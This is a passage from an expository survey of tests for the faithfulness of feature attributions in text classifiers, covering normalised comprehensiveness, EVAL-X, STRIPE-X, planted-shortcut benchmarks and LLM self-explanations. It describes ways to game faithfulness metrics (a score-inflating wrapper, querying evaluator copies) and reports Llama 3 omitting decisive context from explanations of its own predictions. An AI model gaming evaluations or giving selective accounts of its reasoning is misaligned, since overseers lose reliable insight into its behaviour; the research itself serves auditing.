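For comprehensiveness, $s_{\max}$ is the largest fall in confidence that any choice of words of the same length could cause, and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest.

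Suppose two classifiers label the same review and one attribution method explains both. Model A uses the same evidence from many places in the review, so its confidence falls little whichever words are deleted. Model B's confidence falls after any deletion.

| Model | Worst possible score | Method's score | Best possible score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
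| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The method seems to explain B much better than A on the raw scores. After normalisation, its choice of words is close to the best available for A but nearer the worst for B.

Finding the limits requires searching through sets of words. An eight-word review has only 28 pairs of words, but a long review has trillions of sets, too many to try. Beam search reduces the work by keeping only a few promising choices at each step. It can miss the true limits, and Madsen and colleagues found that leave-one-out occasionally beat their beam search.

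RACU is also normalised, but on the assumption that performance is lowest when the whole text is masked. Signed methods can push performance below that level, so they can score above 100%. Normalising with limits found by search would account for this.

Normalising can reverse a comparison between models, as in the example. It can't change the ranking of attribution methods for one model and one text, because every method's score goes through the same formula. But it can change their ranking when scores are averaged over many texts, because the formula stretches some texts' scores more than others'.

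The repair doesn't separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of strange input. Model B's worst score of 0.30 may mean that it handles any damaged text badly. The repair also doesn't stop the wrapper. A successful wrapper makes confidence fall as far as possible when its preferred rationale is deleted, so the normalised score would be 1.

### Random deletion and the amount of text kept

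Another group of repairs changes how the test removes words. Ordinary comprehensiveness deletes the words ranked above a cut-off (the rationale) and keeps the rest, so it treats a word ranked just below the cut-off the same as one ranked last. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) describe an alternative that they credit to a 2024 paper by Zhao and Shan. It uses each word's attribution score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine out of ten random versions of the text.

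The test measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. If $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$ is the shift when important words tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ the shift when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ the shift when all the words are blank, then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

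These are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Zhao and Shan wanted to make the altered inputs less strange. In Huang and Chan's formulation, however, each random version still replaces the whole vector of a missing word with zeros. The average over many versions is smooth, but the model still processes each damaged text separately. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

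Their main criticism concerns the amount of text that survives. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps most of the text, which helps its Soft-NS whether or not it has found the right words. Huang and Chan therefore raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the words on average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. Suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. The original test keeps 1.26 of them on average. With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the test keeps two on average. The words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

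They tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two open models that generate text. The table shows some of Llama's results on IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention, and value zeroing blanks out a word's internal representation.

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original Soft-NS | Soft-NS with equal amounts kept |
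|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores came second in the original test, apparently because they kept the most text. With equal amounts kept, they came last of the nine methods in the full comparison. Attention rose from second-last to first, and value zeroing from last to second. Only 0.05 separates the best method from chance, though, so small differences determine the new order among the real methods.

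The repaired version of comprehensiveness is less convincing. On Llama, random scores still beat attention, value zeroing and one other method on average across five datasets. On Mistral, random scores beat every other method when the texts were single sentences from film reviews.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average score on both models, but its lead on Llama depends entirely on BoolQ, where scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4. Scores on the other four datasets are all below 0.9, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). On Mistral, it led DeepLIFT by only 0.003.

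Huang and Chan note that Grad-ELLM is designed to spread its scores over many words, which suits their test. A test that uses only the ranking of the words might favour other methods. Equalising the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but the result still depends on how a method distributes its scores.

### Faithfulness relative to training

The repairs based on masked training suggest a narrower definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own model, Steerling-8B. This model learns by filling in masked words during its initial training, so masked text resembles the data it was trained on.

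They define faithfulness relative to a particular model, a family of interventions (such as masking words) and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires its scores to predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

$$|\Delta \ell-\hat\Delta \ell|\le\xi$$

$\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's output score, and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, requires a model trained on inputs altered in this way or otherwise prepared for them.

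The toy model for "not bad" shows why the choice of deletion family matters. Its leave-one-out scores are exact when one word is deleted, but when both are deleted they predict a fall of 1.1 instead of 0.3. If the model had masked training, leave-one-out would be perfectly faithful for single deletions, but if the family also included deleting both words, it would be faithful only with a tolerance of at least 0.8.

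The definition makes it harder to call a method faithful without saying for what. But it can be easy to satisfy, because whoever makes the claim chooses the family and the tolerance. For example, leave-one-out meets the agreement condition for single deletions on any model, since it reports the effects of those deletions.

The validity condition also has a gap. The wrapper's detector trained on the same altered inputs the test uses, so the wrapped model would arguably meet the condition. What the model learned to do with those inputs also matters. Requiring the model to give its best estimate of the label from the remaining words would rule the wrapper out, although an auditor would still have to check this on the right masks.

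Hsia and colleagues' other objection is that fixing the problem of unfamiliar inputs doesn't supply a positive reason to think a metric is useful. This applies even to a model that wasn't built to inflate its score. The best reply is that, after masked training, comprehensiveness measures something people might want to know, which is how much less confident the model would be if these words were hidden. An applicant who disputes one sentence in a file may want to know whether the decision depends on it, and the test can run on the model that made the decision.

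That argument supports taking the measurement but doesn't justify using it as a target. A method could find the words whose absence matters most and still leave people no better at predicting the model or catching its mistakes. Even faithful highlights barely improved people's guesses in Arora and colleagues' hotel review study. Madsen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a faithfulness score isn't enough reason to put an explanation into use, and that researchers should also test whether people understand it.

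## EVAL-X and explanations that give away the label

Suppose the selector in an extract-then-classify model reads a whole film review and passes on a single punctuation mark, a full stop if it classifies the review as positive and a comma if negative. The predictor, the model's second part, turns that mark into a label. The model is right whenever the selector is, and the predictor uses only the highlighted token. But a reader who sees a highlighted comma learns nothing about why the review is negative.

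Hsia and colleagues use this example to illustrate encoding, in which the selection itself gives away the label. ERASER couldn't detect the problem, because it didn't score extract-then-classify models for faithfulness.

### How a selector learns a code

Nobody has to program the code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that ordinary training can produce it. They examined L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together to maximise

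$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid x_s)-\lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $x_s$ is the input with everything else masked, and $R(s)$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with the number of selected features. The formula rewards accurate labels and short selections, but it does not require the selected features to be evidence. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature. For reviews, the selector could pick the first word to signal a positive label and the second word to signal a negative one. A selector can also signal degrees of confidence, because even an eight-word review has 256 possible selections.

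This happened with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy from one pixel out of 784, while a model given the whole image reached 97.8%. The pixel was often background, but the predictor could identify the digit from the pixel's position.

A selector can also leave out the feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, but omit the level from its explanation. The predictor can still infer the test result from which image it receives, but the reader doesn't learn that troponin affected the prediction. On artificial data with such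 a feature, L2X and INVASE selected that feature for only 24% to 62% of inputs.

### Scoring with a separate evaluator

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses an evaluator model trained separately from the selector. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of being masked, regardless of its content, and the evaluator learns to predict the true label from the rest:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\ \mathbb E_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q(y\mid x_r)\bigr]$$

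At best, the evaluator learns the probability of the label given the visible features, as with the masked training described earlier. Random masks contain no information about the label, so when only a comma is visible, the evaluator's prediction should barely favor any label. ROAR doesn't prevent masks from giving away the label, because it retrains the model on the selector's own masks, and the model can learn which label they indicate.

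To test a set of rationales, the researchers measure the evaluator's accuracy on them. They also report its AUROC, which for two labels is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If the evaluator does much worse than the original predictor on the same rationales, the rationales probably encode the label. The table shows the accuracies on MNIST.

| Method | Its own predictor | Evaluator |
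|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains its predictor on random masks too, so the predictor can't learn the selector's code. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08. This is good evidence that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

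EVAL-X measures whether the selected words support the label, not whether the original model used them. For the newsgroup classifier, a rationale made of words about religion would score well because those words indicate the topic, even though the classifier relied on message headers. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) point out in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that researchers often confuse explaining the data with explaining the model. To explain the model, Puli and colleagues would replace the true labels with the model's outputs. Even then, the score measures how well the selected words predict the output. If "acting" and "great" usually appear together, either may predict the output, whichever one the model relies on.

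The evaluator also has to handle text unlike its training data. If training hides each word of a 500-word review with a probability of one half, about 250 words remain, and almost always between 215 and 285. A ten-word rationale is far shorter, so a real evaluator has to extrapolate, though a perfect one would handle it correctly. Jethani and colleagues compared their evaluator with separate models trained on each subset of features and got similar results, but long texts have too many subsets for this check.

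### Two ways to pass the test

Hsia and colleagues tried to construct encoded rationales that EVAL-X would not detect, using ERASER's film reviews and a BERT classifier with 92.5% accuracy. They counted a rationale as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy or AUROC was more than 10% below the classifier's. Both of their methods start from the classifier's predicted label and choose words to match it, without examining how the classifier arrived at that label.

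One method needs only the training data. For each word, it divides the word's frequency in reviews with the predicted label by its frequency in the other reviews:

$$\text{ratio}(t)=\frac{P(t\mid \hat y)}{P(t\mid \text{other labels})}$$

If "dull" occurs in 12% of negative reviews and 3% of positive ones, its ratio for a negative prediction is 4. The rationale consists of the review's highest-ratio words. For "The acting is great but the plot is dull", the rationale would probably be "dull" after a negative prediction and "great" after a positive one.

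The other method exploits the evaluator. Someone who has the evaluator's weights can feed it the words of a review one at a time until one produces the predicted label, then present that word as the rationale. Without the weights, they can train their own copies of the evaluator, since the training procedure is simple and uses the classifier's training set. Hsia and colleagues tried this with one copy and with a majority vote of four.

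The table shows the evaluator's accuracy, in percent, for rationales of different lengths.

| Words shown | Highest ratios | Vote of four copies | One copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 77.6 | – | 80.9 |
| 10 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| 20 | 89.4 | – | – |
| 50 | 91.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 83.4 |

The ratio method fails the test with one or five words, passes with ten, and almost matches the classifier with 100. With ten words, its average is only about one point above the cut-off, and results varied by 5.4 points across five training runs of the evaluator, so it would probably have failed with some evaluators.

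Querying copies of the evaluator is less reliable than Hsia and colleagues suggest when they call it trivial. The vote of four copies passes with one word, fails with ten, and passes with 50 only if "10%" means ten percentage points. With the one-word code, the predictor recovered the classifier's label from only 95.5% of the rationales, which lowered the whole model's accuracy from 92.5% to 89.0%. With a single copy, the average result fails at five and ten words, and the spread between runs was at least 10 points at every length. Direct access to the real evaluator should avoid most of these failures, provided that each review contains a suitable word. Hsia and colleagues argue for that case but report no experiment.

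Part of the weakness comes from using accuracy as the score. Suppose that, by chance, 51% of the training reviews with a visible full stop are positive and 51% of those with a visible comma are negative. A perfectly trained evaluator would then predict "positive" from a lone full stop and "negative" from a lone comma, each with only 51% confidence. The punctuation selector from the start would get perfect accuracy, because accuracy counts a 51% guess the same as a 99% one. AUROC has the same problem, since it depends only on the order of the scores. The average log probability given to the right label is more informative. It would be −0.67 for the punctuation marks, against −0.69 for pure guessing and 0 for certainty.

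A long review has hundreds of words to try, and some of them will push an uncertain evaluator toward the right label. These small effects probably differ between copies of the evaluator, which would explain why results with copies varied so much.

### Typical words as evidence and as a code

The ratio method may not encode anything. Hsia and colleagues say that it does because it uses nothing from the classifier except the predicted label. But "dull" is a good reason to call a review negative, and someone who saw only that word would guess the label correctly without knowing any code. The evaluator is therefore correct to count "dull" as support for a negative label.

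The code is visible in reviews with mixed evidence. Suppose 100 reviews contain "dull", 80 of them are negative, and the classifier labels all 100 correctly. The ratio method shows "dull" in the 80 negative reviews and praise in the other 20. A reader who sees "dull" in an ordinary review should be 80% sure that the review is negative. A reader who sees it as a rationale, and knows how the method chooses words, can be certain, because the method shows "dull" only when the review is negative.

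The ratio method therefore combines ordinary evidence with encoding. It is a weak demonstration that EVAL-X misses meaningless codes, because the selected words have meaning and the evaluator did catch the shortest rationales. It shows more convincingly that a high score is little guide to how the classifier works, since the method would select the same words for any classifier that gave the same label, whether it relied on "dull" or on the length of the review. Querying the evaluator is the clearer exploit because it may select words that no reader would connect with either label.

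### A formal definition

Puli and colleagues turn this distinction into a definition. They treat a rationale as two pieces of information, namely which positions the selector chose, $v$, and what the words there are, $a$. Let $E_v=1$ mean that the selector chose exactly those positions. The explanation encodes if, for some set of rationales that occurs with more than zero probability,

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

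The left side is the probability of the label given that these words were selected, and the right side is the probability given only that the text contains them. For "dull", the two values are 1 and 0.8.

An explanation can encode only if the visible words don't determine whether the selector would choose them, and the choice gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. Always showing the first word therefore isn't encoding, and neither is picking words by tossing a coin. When an explanation doesn't encode, readers can interpret its words without considering why they were selected.

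The definition covers both the punctuation selector, which conveys the label entirely through its choice of punctuation, and the omitted troponin result. Puli and colleagues add an example that they associate with Hsia and colleagues' work. In "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", the explanation method uses "not great" to determine that the review is negative, but highlights "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review, even though it describes the day and not the film. Puli and colleagues prove that choosing the single word that best supports the predicted label counts as encoding when the data meet certain conditions.

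This makes encoding much more common than the punctuation example suggests. If a classifier labels a mixed review negative and someone displays only the words LIME marks as supporting that label, the display also depends on evidence the reader can't see. Showing the words that count against the label would help. Puli and colleagues also construct a small attention model in which the word with the highest weight encodes, so the problem isn't limited to models trained to select words.

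### Which scores detect encoding

To test earlier scores, Puli and colleagues use three coin flips, each 0 or 1. If the third coin, the deciding coin, shows 1, the label copies the first coin with a probability of 0.9. If it shows 0, the label copies the second coin with the same probability. Suppose an explanation shows only the coin that the label copies. For someone who sees a 1 on the first coin, the probability that the label is 1 should be 0.7 if they don't know why that coin is shown, but 0.9 if they know that the selector chose it, so the explanation encodes.

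ROAR gives it a perfect score, because once the copied coin is removed, the other two carry no information about the label and no retrained model can do better than guessing. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, which they describe as deleting the selected features instead of masking them.

Puli and colleagues prove that when EVAL-X uses log probabilities instead of accuracy, an explanation with the highest possible score never encodes the label in its choice of words. To reach that score, the visible words must predict the label as well as the full text does, so the choice of words can't add any information about it. This doesn't contradict the results of Hsia and colleagues, who measured accuracy and AUROC with an imperfect evaluator.

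The guarantee also fails to help when rationales must be short, as they usually must. If an explanation of the coins can show only one of them, the encoding explanation gets the best EVAL-X score available. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding and call the result STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\bigr]$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the choice and the label, given the visible values. It measures how much the choice reveals about the label beyond those values, and it is zero if the explanation doesn't encode. Their experiments used a weight $\alpha$ of 20. The scores for the three coins are as follows.

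| Coins shown | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding coin and the copied coin | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the copied coin | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the first coin | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the deciding coin | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The encoding explanation has a penalty of 20 × 0.102, or 2.04. For two equally common labels, an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, the score for guessing, so a lower score means the explanation encodes. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, an encoding explanation always ranks below one that doesn't encode.

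The $\alpha$ needed to detect encoding depends on how much the explanation encodes, so a fixed weight of 20 can miss explanations that encode only a little. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. An explanation that showed only the relevant photograph scored −0.41 on EVAL-X and −0.87 on STRIPE-X, which correctly put it below −0.69. With half the weight, it would have scored −0.64, which is above that threshold. A larger weight isn't automatically safer, because it also magnifies the errors of the trained models used to compute the penalty.

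STRIPE-X found encoding in REAL-X, the method that had looked best in the original EVAL-X study. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch of the picture, it always showed the relevant photograph and never the colour. REAL-X had always included the deciding feature in Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, but there it could select as many features as it needed, with a small penalty for each.

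Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a badly trained evaluator can make EVAL-X scores misleading. In their example, the evaluator wrongly treats one meaningless feature as certain evidence of label 1 and another as certain evidence of label 0. An explanation that shows whichever feature matches the label gets a perfect score, much as in Hsia and colleagues' query method. The STRIPE-X penalty should still expose it, because it uses a separate model to measure how strongly the choice depends on the label. But Puli and colleagues didn't test the film-review exploits, so their experiments don't show how well the penalty works on long texts.

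A better STRIPE-X score also doesn't mean a more useful explanation. Highlighting the first word of every review never encodes, so if the penalty for encoding has a large enough weight, this method would outrank an informative rationale that encodes a little. Readers can use the score to judge whether to take the highlighted words at face value, but they may prefer a slightly one-sided rationale to one that doesn't encode and gives them no information.

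### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested words that a language model had picked to explain its own prediction. They gave Llama 3, an open model released in 2024, reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", so the ending determined which adjective described the film. They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had based its choice on.

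For this review, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" with the plain ending and only "resplendent" with the reversal. In more than 70% of cases, it picked the adjective that described the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69. Someone who saw only the adjectives would wrongly conclude that nothing else in the review mattered.

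The result comes from one artificial template and a model that is old by 2026 standards, so it doesn't show how often language models do this with ordinary text. The omission is understandable, since many people asked for the important words would probably leave out "that is it" too, but the explanation is still incomplete.

Language models now give most of their explanations as sentences, not selections of words, so the definition doesn't apply to them directly. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends a related idea, sufficiency, to free text. (Ranganath also co-wrote the EVAL-X and STRIPE-X papers.) A highlighted rationale is sufficient, in this paper's sense, if other inputs with the same selected words would lead to the same output. A sentence has no fixed set of matching inputs, so the paper's measure, SCSuff, has the model write inputs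 that match the explanation.

1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. Given only the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers the question for each new input.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the original one.

Suppose, for example, that Llama 3 explained its label by saying that the film was "hollow". If some of the new inputs included the reversal and got the opposite label, the explanation would be insufficient. This depends on which inputs the model generates, so a model that never generated a reversal would give its own explanation a better score. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, unless an explanation completely determines the output, it can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another.

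They found that explanations from language models were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. SCSuff generalises only the part of the test that measures whether an explanation is informative enough, not the penalty for encoding. An explanation consisting only of "the review is negative" would lead the model to write other negative reviews, and the matching answers could make the explanation look sufficient.

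## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Deletion scores and EVAL-X cannot establish which words a model used, but researchers can train a model to rely on a token they choose. They insert the token into some of the training texts, make it determine the label, confirm that the model has learned the rule, and check whether each attribution method ranks the token first.

A developer could add the made-up token "#0" to a few thousand reviews, whatever their content, and label them all negative. If the trained model then labels "I like this movie. #0 The acting is great." negative, a method that ranks "movie" or "acting" above "#0" is wrong. In contrast, the random punctuation that Kamp and colleagues used contained nothing to find.

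### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed a test of this kind for developers who want to find shortcuts, which are rules a model learns from its training data that fail elsewhere. They cite BERT models that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The meaning of "3" in that rating depends on the other words and their order, so they planted three kinds of shortcut.

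| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same rule, but only if another special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label |

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a kind of shortcut.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the special tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Add these copies to the original training data, and build a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
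3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of each test text with each attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The synthetic copies made the datasets 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the label, so the model couldn't treat a special token as a sign that a text was synthetic.

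In the step 4 check, models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The ordinary words in those texts therefore did not help predict the label. They might still have slightly changed the confidence of the models trained on the mixed data, but they almost never outweighed the shortcut.

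The main score is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens, either one or two:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

$D$ is the set of test texts, $T_k(x)$ contains the method's top $k$ tokens for text $x$, and $G(x)$ contains the planted tokens. A method that always finds one of two planted tokens scores 0.5. The other score, mean rank, measures how far down the method's ranked list one has to go to find all the planted tokens.

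### Which method found the shortcut

The table shows precision on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and on whole reviews (IMDb). The LSTM reads the text in both directions. Integrated Gradients starts from a mask placeholder for BERT and from an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method and model | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDb, single | IMDb, context | IMDb, pair |
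|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients, BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
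| LIME, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the plain gradient clearly worked best for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input had perfect precision for a single token on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT.

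A single token decides the label here, so Neely and colleagues' suggestion that several conflicting rankings might be equally faithful doesn't hold. If one method finds that token 99% of the time and another 29% of the time on the same BERT model, at least some of the disagreement comes from methods missing it. The methods also come in a different order than on ERASER, where LIME usually beat the plain gradient.

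A method that found a single planted token could still fail when there were two. On the LSTM trained on IMDb, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context. A reader would have had to go through 212 tokens on average to find both planted ones, compared with 161 in a random ranking, so the method must often have ranked a token that the model needed near the bottom.

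The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT on SST-2 with a single planted token, scoring tokens by the length of the gradient gave a precision of 0.99. Scoring them by the average of the gradient's components gave only about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study that averaged the components found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

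Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single tokens on BERT, its precision on SST-2 was 0.29 with all-zero embeddings, 0.71 with mask placeholders and 0.79 with padding tokens. On IMDb, the same three baselines gave 0.59, 0.99 and 0.28, so padding went from best to worst. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME benefited more from extra computation, and its precision for single tokens on BERT in a set of Wikipedia comments rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

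All these figures come from one training run per model, on English texts with two labels. Retraining might therefore erase a small gap between two methods, though it is unlikely to erase the difference between 0.99 and 0.29.

### Leaving the model no alternative

An inserted mark is a valid right answer only if the model needs it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that some earlier image tests did not ensure this. In one, the background of each picture revealed whether it showed a dog or a bird, and the test counted only the background as correct, though a model could do just as well using the animal alone. They similarly criticized *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), an image benchmark that had reported that some methods tend to credit unimportant features.

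Their solution is to scramble the labels before planting anything. Each label in a two-class dataset stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise. A model that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$, the original content is useless. The researchers then add a mark that matches the new labels, and any model that clearly exceeds $p^*$ must be using it. They measure the share of all attribution that goes to the planted features $F$:

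$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

If only the mark predicts the label and the model is almost perfect, this share should be close to 1.

In a test on text, beer reviews were given random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" was then changed to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention learned the rule and was right more than 97% of the time. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Across 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. Someone looking at the attention weights would not have guessed the rule. As in the attention dispute, the likely reason is that a BiLSTM mixes information between positions before attention is applied.

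Extract-then-classify models did much better on the same reviews. When set to select between 7% and 15% of the words, nearly all of them chose articles almost perfectly. But in a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review and were random in the other. The models then also selected some of the random articles, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The predictions were still over 97% accurate, so the classifier was evidently ignoring those words, but a reader would have taken them for evidence.

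Zhou and colleagues also planted five kinds of mark in photographs of birds. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but when the marked region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the attribution on average, compared with the 40% that random attribution would have given. Watermarks were easier to detect when their presence indicated the label than when their absence did.

### Signals nobody is looking for

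In these tests, the researchers know which token or mark to look for, but a developer with a faulty model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a model estimating bone age could learn to recognise the tag. They called a model spurious if adding the tag moved more than 85% of other images into the pre-puberty class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

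They then compared attribution maps on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for bone age.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
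| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods marked the tag when the spurious model used it, but they marked it almost as strongly for a normal model that ignored it. A mark on a suspicious feature can therefore be a false alarm. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead, no method reliably showed that the model depended on it.

The last row represents a developer who has only untagged images. High similarity means the spurious model's maps look normal and give no warning. Adebayo and colleagues say the methods can't conclusively detect an unknown signal. Their conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, but the other three values indicate weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so those maps did change. But a developer with only one model has nothing to compare the maps with, and the change doesn't point to a tag that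 isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown signals.

The results of a study with 200 people were also not very encouraging. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a model that relied on spurious signals a median rating of 3 out of 5 for deployment, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such signals. Without explanations, the median was 4.

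To find an unknown shortcut in text, a developer has to read examples that contain it. If a shortcut appears in one review in a thousand, a developer who inspects 100 random reviews has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The developer must also recognise it as a shortcut, which is easier when the highlighted text looks odd, like "#0" or the message headers in the newsgroup posts, than when it is an ordinary word like "acting" in a film review.

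### Logic traps and the case against planted tokens

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why three common kinds of test can mislead. One is comparison with human highlights, which assumes that models use the evidence people would use. The researchers trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then removed the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of those answers might leave out the question, and a comparison with human highlights would penalise it for doing so.

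A deletion test is itself an attribution method, so it can favour methods that resemble it, as ERASER may have favoured LIME. Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on the same BERT model. Marg averages over likely replacements for a word, and HEDGE scores a group of words by blanking out the rest of the sentence. Higher is better in each column.

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test blanks out unimportant words |
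|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method won the test that most resembled it, so a researcher could make any of the three look best.

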